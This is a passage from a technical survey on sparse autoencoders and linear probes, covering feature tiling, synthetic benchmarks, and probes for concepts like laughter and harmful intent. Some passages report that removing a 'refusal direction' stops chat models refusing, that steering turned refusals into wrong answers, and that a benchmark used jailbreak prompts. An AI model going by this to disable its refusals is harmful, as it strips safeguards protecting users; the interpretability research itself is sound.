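The number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$ if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, but only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ if $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary 100 times as wide would cover only about 29 times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others needed one latent each, and an SAE with 100 million latents had latents for only 3 million features.

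Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Michaud and colleagues do not settle the question. When they trained SAEs on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. A likely reason is that a flat boundary cuts off a short arc only at one distance from the centre, and cuts off a longer arc on larger circles. Real features vary in intensity, which the researchers think is probably the best argument against runaway tiling.

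Their estimate of $\alpha$ isn't evidence of runaway tiling either. In Gemma Scope SAEs, the firing frequency of latents falls with rank at a slope between $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, from which the researchers infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. Firing frequencies are unreliable evidence in any case, since absorption and tiling both distort them. Heavy tiling of a low-dimensional shape should also produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but the researchers found few in Gemma Scope. The months in Mistral 7B seem to occupy dozens of latents, which makes them hard to interpret, but a large dictionary would still have plenty of room for rare concepts.

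### Testing the geometric explanation

A researcher can explain away any missing latent by saying that the concept's geometry doesn't fit a single latent, because there is always another shape that nobody has tried. The explanation becomes testable if the researcher says in advance what shape the concept has and how many dimensions it occupies.

If tiling explains why no single latent matches the concept, a group of latents should recover it. As with a single latent, the match must hold on fresh text and beat the best match from an untrained SAE. The group should also beat a random group of the same size, since a large enough set of latents can fit almost anything. If the concept can be read from the activations but not from any group of latents, tiling is not the explanation, and the missing information must be in the reconstruction error. If it can't be read from either, the geometric explanation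 is no evidence that the model has the concept.

A group can also look convincing because several concepts tend to occur in the same texts. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured this risk on artificial data made from 128 known features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. They compared single latents, groups formed after training, and a block-sparse dictionary, whose basic unit is a block of several directions that switch on together. The scores are the average share of each feature's variance that the best match recovered:

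| Method | Features independent | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Latents grouped by a principal-component method | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse dictionary | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping recovered much of what single latents missed, as the geometric explanation predicts. But both grouping methods did worse when features were correlated, probably because they merged separate concepts.

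The explanation also predicts that a dictionary with multidimensional units should capture the whole concept in one unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced the block-sparse design and reported scores of 0.93 to 0.97 on its own artificial data, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. An outside check, using settings chosen to suit the blocks, produced the lower figure of 0.77. Some curved features still split between two blocks, and which ones split depended on the seed. In real image models, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were spread over several blocks. Neither a missing block nor a missing latent therefore proves that the model lacks the concept. In both sets of artificial data, activations were sums of low-dimensional shapes, as the block design assumes, so the results can't show that language models are built this way.

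If dictionaries differ because some concepts are curved, two dictionaries should have different individual latents but capture the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern when they compared SAEs of different designs. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the latents' activity matched well when measured only on points from a particular manifold. This supports their account for concepts already known to be curved. They did not test SAEs that differed only in their random seed.

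SAEs can also miss concepts for reasons other than curved geometry. The SAE trained on web text had no good latent for refusal, but an SAE of the same design trained on chat text did, so a single latent could express the concept. Absorption appears even in simulations where every feature is a straight line. Google DeepMind's team found no good single latent for harmful prompts, although a linear probe on the same activations was almost perfect. The probe projects the activations onto a single direction and applies a threshold, as a latent in a ReLU SAE does. A latent with that direction could have detected the concept, so something other than geometry must explain its absence, such as the training text or the sparsity penalty. For a yes-or-no concept, a researcher can try a linear probe before blaming the geometry. Curvature is a more plausible explanation for concepts with many ordered values,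 such as years or colours, where no single direction gives the value.

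## Measuring misses where the true features are known

When an SAE trained on a real language model lacks a feature, nobody can be sure that the model has it. Researchers can remove this doubt by making artificial activations out of features they have chosen. They train an SAE on these activations without showing it the features, then count how many it finds. Because the researchers put every feature into the data, any feature the SAE misses is a discovery failure.

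### How the tests work

The researcher gives each feature $i$ a direction $\mathbf{f}_i$ of length 1, usually at random, and a probability $p_i$ of being active. An artificial activation is the sum of whichever features are active:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i \, c_i \, \mathbf{f}_i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and otherwise 0, and $c_i$ is the strength of the feature.

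The simplest score is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest latent,

$$\text{recovery}_i = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) ,$$

and a feature counts as found if this exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Under this rule one latent can count for two features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by pairing features with latents in the way Song and colleagues paired the latents of two dictionaries. With $P$ for the best one-to-one pairing, it is

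$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(F, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in P} \left| \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \right| ,$$

where $F$ is the number of latents. Both scores look only at decoder directions. To check when latents fire, researchers treat each latent as a detector for its matching feature and compute its F1 score.

A latent can have the right direction and still never fire when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this on a tiny network with 22 well-represented features. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 features had a latent that matched their direction with a similarity of at least 0.90 but never fired when the feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 did. One cause is that the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. If the similarity score ignores the sign, a single latent matches both features of a pair,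 although it can fire for only one.

Bal's network also shows that knowing the features isn't always enough to measure an SAE's misses, because the network may not represent all of them. It had to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, and it dropped the ten least important ones. Scoring the SAE on all 32 would have wrongly counted those ten as misses.

### A dictionary of the right size

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first released in February 2026, used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a narrow dictionary or a wrong L0 could not explain a miss. The data came in two versions, one with equally frequent features and one with a long tail of frequencies, from about one activation in 16 to one in 316,000.

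They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit on active latents to a whole batch, so the number can vary between activations. When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. The TopK SAE found 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to identify nearly all of them.

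An SAE can reconstruct this well without the right directions because it has so many combinations of latents to choose from. There are about $5 \times 10^{51}$ ways to pick 20 latents out of 3,200, and the space has only 100 dimensions. The 0.8 similarity threshold for counting a feature as found is hard to reach by chance. In an untrained dictionary of this size, the closest latent to a feature would typically have a similarity of about 0.35.

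When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features and the others found 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The same bias towards common features produces the frequency threshold in real SAEs.

The researchers suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit leaves training less room for alternative solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to real models, and other artificial data reverse it. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used 768 dimensions with about 60 active features and varied the total number of features. With equal frequencies, the average similarity between true features and their matched latents was:

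| Number of features | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Longer tails reduced recovery, so a miss rate measured in one setting may not hold for the same SAE design in another. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which setting best resembles a real model.

They also developed a method without an encoder. For each activation, the method searches for the sparse set of latent values that best reconstructs it, then uses those values to update the dictionary. This recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 combinations of size and frequency that they tried, so here too the activations contained the features that the SAEs had missed.

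The encoder causes some misses even when the decoder has the right directions. In the ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, the correlation between the latents' values and the true values was 0.83. When Choi and colleagues kept the decoder and recomputed the values by searching, the correlation rose to 0.98. A researcher with an unreliable latent in a real SAE could try this without retraining. Recomputing won't help if the directions are wrong, as in the TopK SAE with 12,288 features, where it left the correlation at 0.02.

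Their results also support treating disagreement between random seeds as a warning sign. Across methods and settings, the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds correlated at 0.90 with how well they recovered the true features. Agreement alone doesn't prove a dictionary is right, since every run could make the same mistake, such as absorption.

Training can also end at a poor solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on data in which some features occurred only together with others. In the two-feature case, merging such features gives the lowest possible loss in theory. None of the 200 runs merged them, and none recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median similarity of the best matches was only 0.5–0.7, and the SAEs activated about ten times as many latents as there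 were active features. Knowing which dictionary minimizes the loss is therefore not enough to predict which one training will produce.

### Adding hierarchy and correlation

Features in these artificial datasets are mostly independent, whereas real concepts overlap and nest. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. Some features also tend to occur together. Each activation contains about 34 active features.

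The standard SAE for this test has 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. This means at least three-quarters of the 16,384 features can't have a latent of their own. The MCC averages over only 4,096 pairs, so a dictionary could score a perfect 1 and still lack 12,288 features. It measures how accurate the latents are, but it is a poor measure of how complete the dictionary is. The test also doesn't cover very rare concepts, since even its rarest features are active about once in 2,000 activations.

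Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the same activations with the true labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent features. So even a method that reads a single direction could avoid most of the SAEs' errors on common features. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer examples but also fire more often when the feature was absent.

A more elaborate encoder did not improve feature recovery in this test. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. They had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed better but recovered the features less well. They conclude that the encoder was using accidental overlaps between features. Choi and colleagues' search did not have this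 problem, but their method also discourages similar latents from firing together, and their features were independent.

The training settings seem to matter as much as the design. In the sanity checks paper's own run of SAEs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last of four designs. With 20 active latents, its average best similarity was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK.

### Which standard scores track recovery

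Researchers can't compute an MCC for a real language model, so they rely on indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a study from May 2026, checked several of these on SynthSAEBench, where the MCC is available. The scores come from SAEBench, the most widely used set of SAE tests:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from the few latents that best predict it.
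- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts. It removes the latents for the unwanted concept and checks whether the classifier improves.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs and calculated the rank correlation between each score and the MCC. A useful score should have a clearly positive correlation.

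| Score | Fewest latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (1 or 16) | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Of the three metrics, Chanin considers only sparse probing reasonably reliable. A perfect dictionary, with 4,096 true directions and exact values, scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training when calculated by removing 500 latents, as if training made the SAE worse.

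A high sparse probing score shows that information about a concept is present somewhere in the dictionary, but not that the concept has an accurate latent of its own. Probes using 16 latents could detect single features with over 99% accuracy in nearly every SAE, although the SAEs' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin could not check automatic interpretability scores, which need real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country the model gives for Paris, while leaving others alone. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests these scores on real activations by giving them dictionaries with random parts. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can move, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A frozen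 encoder fixes the directions that determine when latents fire, although their thresholds can still change. These were the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at one layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
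| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Some of the random versions come close to the trained SAE on probing and RAVEL, as they do on interpretability scores. But these versions are still partly trained. Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should fire, and probing and interpretability scores mostly depend on that. A soft-frozen direction can also move far enough to have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, while keeping a similarity of 0.8 with the starting point itself.

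The frozen encoder is a stricter test of firing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs beat the random versions by a statistically significant margin in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and RAVEL. Shi and colleagues also cite a GPT-2 experiment that tested whether editing a few latents could control which person's name the model gave at the end of a sentence, and a frozen decoder did much worse on that test.

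### Does artificial data assume the answer?

Artificial activations are sums of straight directions, as the SAE's design assumes. If a real model stores a concept as a curve, or divides up the subject differently, then recovery rates from this data don't apply to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark sets a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is very unlikely to work on a real model.

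Even so, the benchmark may not predict results on real models well, since artificial data can be harder in other ways. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, reading one of them along its own direction picks up interference of about $\sqrt{19/100} = 0.44$ from the rest, against a signal of about 1. With 34 active in 768 dimensions, the interference is about 0.21. The researchers behind the sanity checks argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder, but their miss rates may partly result from this interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, or how much they correlate or overlap.

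### Board games as a middle case

A network that plays a board game is a compromise, because it learns its own representations but the rules define exactly what is on the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used small networks trained on lists of moves from chess or Othello. The chess network was trained on 16 million human games without ever being shown a picture of the board, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs on each network and looked for properties such as "there is a knight on f3".

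Their first score, coverage, takes the best latent for each property in a set $G$ and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g) .$$

Here $F_1(i,t;g)$ is the F1 score for detecting property $g$ by checking whether latent $i$ exceeds a share $t$ of its maximum value. The second score, board reconstruction, can use several latents for each property. It selects the latents that detect the property with at least 95% precision, then predicts the property in new games whenever any of those latents fires.

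Shi and colleagues give the results for the position of chess pieces:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The probes show that the network represents the board almost perfectly, so the low coverage is a failure of the SAEs. Much of the apparently missing information was still in the dictionary, spread over latents that each activated on only some of the relevant positions. A researcher who looked for one latent per square would have greatly underestimated how much of the board the network represents.

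Some gaps may instead arise because the network represents the concepts poorly. For 6 of 15 strategic concepts, such as pins, even the probes had an F1 below 0.95, and the SAEs did worst on these same concepts. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their scores depend on which properties the researcher thinks to list.

High scores could also mislead. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the board reconstruction score was still 0.52. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces on their starting squares, which are easy to guess from the early moves. Probes on an untrained network also detected castling rights with a score of 0.89, because these rights correlate with the move number and the notation.

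### Good latents from untrained models

In chess, an SAE on an untrained network finds almost nothing about the board. But when Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on trained and random language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the two got similar interpretability scores in many settings, especially for the larger models. The researchers trained the SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had a language model explain them, and tested whether the explanations predicted where each latent fired.

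The scores dropped to about chance when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the latents depend on patterns in the text that even a random network passes on. Heap and colleagues point out that a word such as "serendipitous" is rare, so text already has the sparse structure that an SAE is trained to find. But a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

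Latents from random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, while latents at later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

A latent that fires on the word "deception" is weak evidence that the model has learned a concept of deception, because a random network's activations also carry information about which word is present. To test for the concept itself, a researcher can check whether an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model has an equally good latent, and whether the original latent also fires on descriptions of deceit that don't use the word.

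### How far a missing latent should change one's mind

These miss rates fit the same kind of calculation as the one for retrained SAEs, which left out chance matches. Let $m$ be the miss rate, the chance that the search finds no latent for a concept the model has. Let $f$ be the chance that it finds a convincing latent for a concept the model lacks. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

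$$\frac{P(\text{has} \mid \text{no latent})}{P(\text{lacks} \mid \text{no latent})} = \frac{P(\text{has})}{P(\text{lacks})} \times \frac{m}{1 - f} .$$

The table below shows how likely the model is to have the concept when a search has failed to find it, for two starting probabilities. It uses miss rates from the artificial data with 3,200 features and sets $f$ to zero. All inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates for a real language model.

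| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, equal frequencies | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| TopK, long-tailed frequencies | 57% | 36% | 84% |
| Other designs, long-tailed frequencies | 92% | 48% | 89% |
| BatchTopK, equal frequencies | 99.9% | 50% | 90% |

A missing latent is almost conclusive evidence that the model lacks the concept in the first case but almost no evidence in the last, although both rows are for SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. A good reason to think the model has the concept, such as its ability to list the London boroughs, should therefore usually outweigh a missing latent.

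Chance matches weaken the evidence from both finding a latent and not finding one. If $f$ is 20%, the miss rate is 57% and the model starts with a 50% probability of having the concept, finding no latent lowers that probability to 42%, compared with 36% if there were no chance matches. Finding one raises it only to 68%.

The 57% averages over common and rare features, so it understates the miss rate for a rare one. A feature also counts as missed if no latent has a similarity above 0.8, whereas someone studying a real model might accept a rougher match or a group of latents. If the starting probability that the model has the concept is 90% and chance matches are negligible, a failed search makes absence more likely than presence only if the miss rate is below about 11%. In the long-tailed data, even the best SAE missed more than half of the features.

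## Probing and intervening on the model's own activations

A missing latent is often weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, so it makes sense to look at the activations themselves. For a concept that has a name, the most direct test is a linear probe trained on activations from texts with and without the concept. Unlike an SAE, a probe is trained to detect only that concept, however rare it is in ordinary text.

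### Three probes for one concept

To find out where a concept gets lost, a researcher can train three probes on the same labelled texts. The first uses the raw activation, the second uses all the SAE's latent values, and the third uses only the best single latent. The researcher must score the probes on texts that weren't used to train them or to choose the latent.

A common score is the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher value than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The scores below are invented, for a concept such as "is about Camden":

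| Raw activation | All latents | Best latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | The dictionary has a good latent, and the search or the label was at fault |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | One latent covers most examples but misses some |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.55 | Several latents share the concept |
| 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | The SAE lost most of the information |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | The concept is present, but not in a form that a linear probe can read |
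| 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | There is no sign of the concept at this layer and token |

The second and third rows follow from simple arithmetic. If a latent misses a share $q$ of the positive examples and never fires on negative ones, the missed examples tie with the negatives, so

$$\text{AUC} = (1 - q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2} .$$

A latent that misses a fifth of the examples scores 0.90. If ten latents each cover a different tenth of the examples, each scores 0.55, but together they score 1.

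The fifth row can occur because latents are not linear functions of the activation. Suppose the concept is "moderate temperature" and its activations lie between those for hot and cold. No single threshold separates the middle from both ends. But if the SAE has one latent for hot and one for cold, a probe on the latents can detect "moderate" by both being inactive.

The second probe needs the most care because an SAE can have many more latents than there are labelled texts. The probe can then fit its training examples by accident and do badly on new ones. A low score in the second column may therefore be due to too few examples rather than lost information.

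### What researchers have found

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran all three probes on CosyVoice3, a speech synthesiser with a small language model at its core. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents. For laughter, they used 500 clips of people laughing and 500 of neutral speech:

| Layer | Raw activation | All latents | One latent |
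|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.948 | 0.805 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.909 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.929 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.695 |

From layer 8 on, the SAE kept nearly all the information needed to separate the clips, but the chosen latent did not hold all of it. If that latent had no false alarms, a score of 0.929 would mean it missed about 14% of the laughter, and a score of 0.695 would mean it missed about 61%. Results for emotions and accents were similar, with average single-latent scores between 0.76 and 0.93 from layer 4 on.

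These single-latent scores may be too low, because the researchers used the latent with the largest weight in the all-latent probe. When several latents share a concept, a different one might do better alone. The perfect scores may overstate how well the probes detect laughter, because the laughter and the neutral speech came from different collections of recordings. A probe could partly have learned to recognise the collection, for example by its background noise.

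In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in text. They tested Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B on sentences generated from a grammar, so that they knew each sentence's tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. A classifier that used all the latents recovered every concept almost perfectly, but it generally took about ten latents for accuracy to level off. Ordinary probes matched the labels much better than the best single latents did.

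The broadest comparison is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, so these probes fall between the second and third probes of the three-way design.

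For each task, the researchers chose the best method on validation data and scored it on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. When data was plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to help in harder conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation. But SAE probes did not help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the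 two lead researchers describe these results as "substantially more negative" than those they had published earlier.

Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they use clean labels and test data that closely resembles the training data. The standard condition in the 113-task study fits this description, but the researchers also tested wrong labels and changed texts.

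An average over 113 tasks can't establish whether a dictionary lacks a particular concept, and an SAE probe that scores slightly below logistic regression may still capture most of the information. In this study, using more latents improved the SAE probes, while the width of the dictionary made relatively little difference. We would expect this if concepts are usually spread over several latents and wider dictionaries don't gather them into one.

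### The dispute over harmful intent

The gap between probe and latent was larger in the work at Google DeepMind, where a probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly and no single latent fitted even the training examples. Smith and colleagues had chosen prompts that were hard to classify by looking for alarming words. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but only asked how many words it had, or told the model to ignore it. Some harmful prompts used a jailbreak, and they labeled these "harmful" even if the model complied. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe.

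Smith and colleagues give two explanations and do not choose between them. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that the model has, or the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept. In the second case, the SAE is working as intended, and the probe has combined many other concepts into something that matches the labels.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post describes a third possibility, that the model might have its own concept that matches the benchmark's idea of harmful intent in nearly every case, but not all. A latent for the model's concept would then score worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels, though the latent might be more useful for predicting the model's behavior. The commenter suggests predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse, instead of a human-chosen label.

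Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues in the same discussion that these experiments don't test whether an SAE's decomposition is complete. He expects that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. A member of the DeepMind team replies that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implies the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

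Marks's point applies to the probes that used 20 latents, which may have done worse on new jailbreaks only because using few latents is a poor way to make a classifier robust. The point applies less to the single-latent result on the training examples, because a latent for harmful intent, as the benchmark defines it, would have fitted those examples. So the dictionary has no such latent, but the result doesn't show whether the model has a single feature that the latent should have matched.

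### What a successful probe may have learned

A probe for a concept can score well even if the model lacks that concept. For example, if the activation identifies the current word, a probe trained to recognise nouns can memorise which words are nouns.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, deal with this by using control tasks, a method that Hewitt and Liang introduced. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, with the same overall proportions as the real labels, and trains a second probe to predict these labels. Only memorisation can solve this task. The difference between the scores is the probe's selectivity:

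$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on real labels} - \text{score on random labels} .$$

If a probe for nouns is 95% accurate on real labels and 90% accurate on random ones, most of its success could come from memorizing the labels. Memorization explains much less if the accuracy on random labels is 60%.

Control tasks suit concepts that apply to single words. For a concept that applies to a whole prompt, a researcher can compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this with 784 factual questions, probing the activation of Qwen3-1.7B just before it began its answer. A probe predicted with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended, but a classifier given only the question's text reached about 95%, mainly because the questions mention years.

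Whether to subtract the text classifier's score from the probe's depends on the concept. "Is about Camden" is a property of the text, so a text classifier should do well on it, and its success is no evidence that the model lacks the concept. "Is about to give a false answer" is supposed to be a property of the model, so if a probe for it does no better than a text classifier, there is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the content of the question.

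Probes can also confuse two concepts that tend to occur together. Mueller and colleagues made positive sentiment increasingly common in their science sentences. The probes' scores stayed steady until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.5 and then declined, but they remained better than the SAEs' scores up to about 0.9.

### Whether the model uses the information

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is there. A model's activations carry much that it doesn't need, and Shi and colleagues point out that networks with random weights already make many properties of their input linearly readable. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher can remove it and see what changes. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the concept's direction, with length 1, this means replacing each activation by

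$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{r} .$$

Removing the refusal direction stopped chat models from refusing, which clearly showed that they used it. But an intervention can also have almost no effect. Shi and colleagues describe single neurons in the Pythia models that detect French text. Silencing one of these neurons raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

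Removing a direction may have little effect even if the language model uses the information, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere and use that copy instead. A large effect can also mislead, since removing a direction also removes part of every concept that overlaps with it. Removing random directions of the same kind shows how much damage to expect from any such change.

A researcher can also add a direction instead of removing it. Koriagin and colleagues increased a latent labelled "laughter-like vocal events" at layer 20 of the speech model, and the probability of laughter in the output rose from 0.015 to 0.791. The latent chosen by the laughter probe at the same layer had scored only 0.695. A dictionary can therefore contain a latent that controls a concept well even when a single-latent probe for that concept scores poorly.

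Kazei's experiments show that a latent that predicts a behavior well may not control it. When Qwen refuses a question, it usually opens with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff". One latent promotes this opening, and pushing it made all 30 of the wrong answers tested begin like refusals. Another latent, for apologies, was active on 97% of refusals, so it would make a good detector, but pushing it at comparable strength never produced an apology.

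The pushes also suggest that the refusal direction determines how an answer starts, not whether the model knows the fact. A strong push along the probe's direction made 97% of wrong answers open like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words of a refusal without changing the activations had about the same effect. Pushing the opposite way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct answers correct.

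Intervening on one concept can also change others, even when the latent used responds only to that concept in a detection test. Mueller and colleagues found that most latents tracked only one of the concepts they studied, yet intervening on the best latent for a concept often changed several.

Wang and colleagues measure a model's use of a concept without changing the model. They calculate how strongly the next-token loss would respond to small changes in the activation, and what share of that response lies in the directions a probe uses for the concept. They then subtract the result for a control task to isolate the part specific to the concept. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, this measure for parts of speech peaked early in training and then fell, while probe performance for most concepts kept rising or levelled off. So a probe can still read a concept easily after the loss has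 become less sensitive to it. The measure covers only small changes and depends on the probe having found the right directions.

Such evidence fits the six levels of claim that Shi and colleagues distinguish:

| Level | Claim about the concept |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some method predicts it better with the activation than without |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder reads it to a stated accuracy |
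| 3. Identification | The researcher has recovered the model's own direction for it |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts effects that the researcher did not use to build it |

A successful probe supports level 1 or 2, and a successful intervention can support level 5, but reaching a higher level doesn't guarantee reaching the lower ones. Kazei found three refusal directions, one with a probe, one from an SAE latent, and one by searching directly for the vector that best promotes a refusal opening. Any two were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing along each had much the same effect. This is evidence that an intervention can control refusal without identifying the model's own direction,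 because at most one of three such different directions could be that one.

In the dispute over harmful intent, the near-perfect probe establishes level 2 on this scale. The missing latent is an error if a dictionary should list everything readable from the activations. If a dictionary should list only the variables the model computes with, the missing latent can be called an error only after an intervention on the probe's direction shows that the model uses that direction.

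### When a probe fails

A failed probe is usually stronger evidence of absence than a missing latent, because the probe is trained to detect that specific concept. If a probe misses 5% of the concepts a model represents at the site and never detects one that is absent, a failure lowers the probability that the concept is there from 50% to 5%. If a sparse autoencoder misses 57% of them, a missing latent lowers that probability only to 36%. But the 5% is an assumption, and a probe can fail for several reasons other than absence.

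The first is the layer probed. In the speech model, the laughter probe scored 0.885 at the earliest layer and 1.000 at layer 8. A researcher who probed only the earliest layer would have underestimated what the model represents, and might have found nothing for a more abstract concept.

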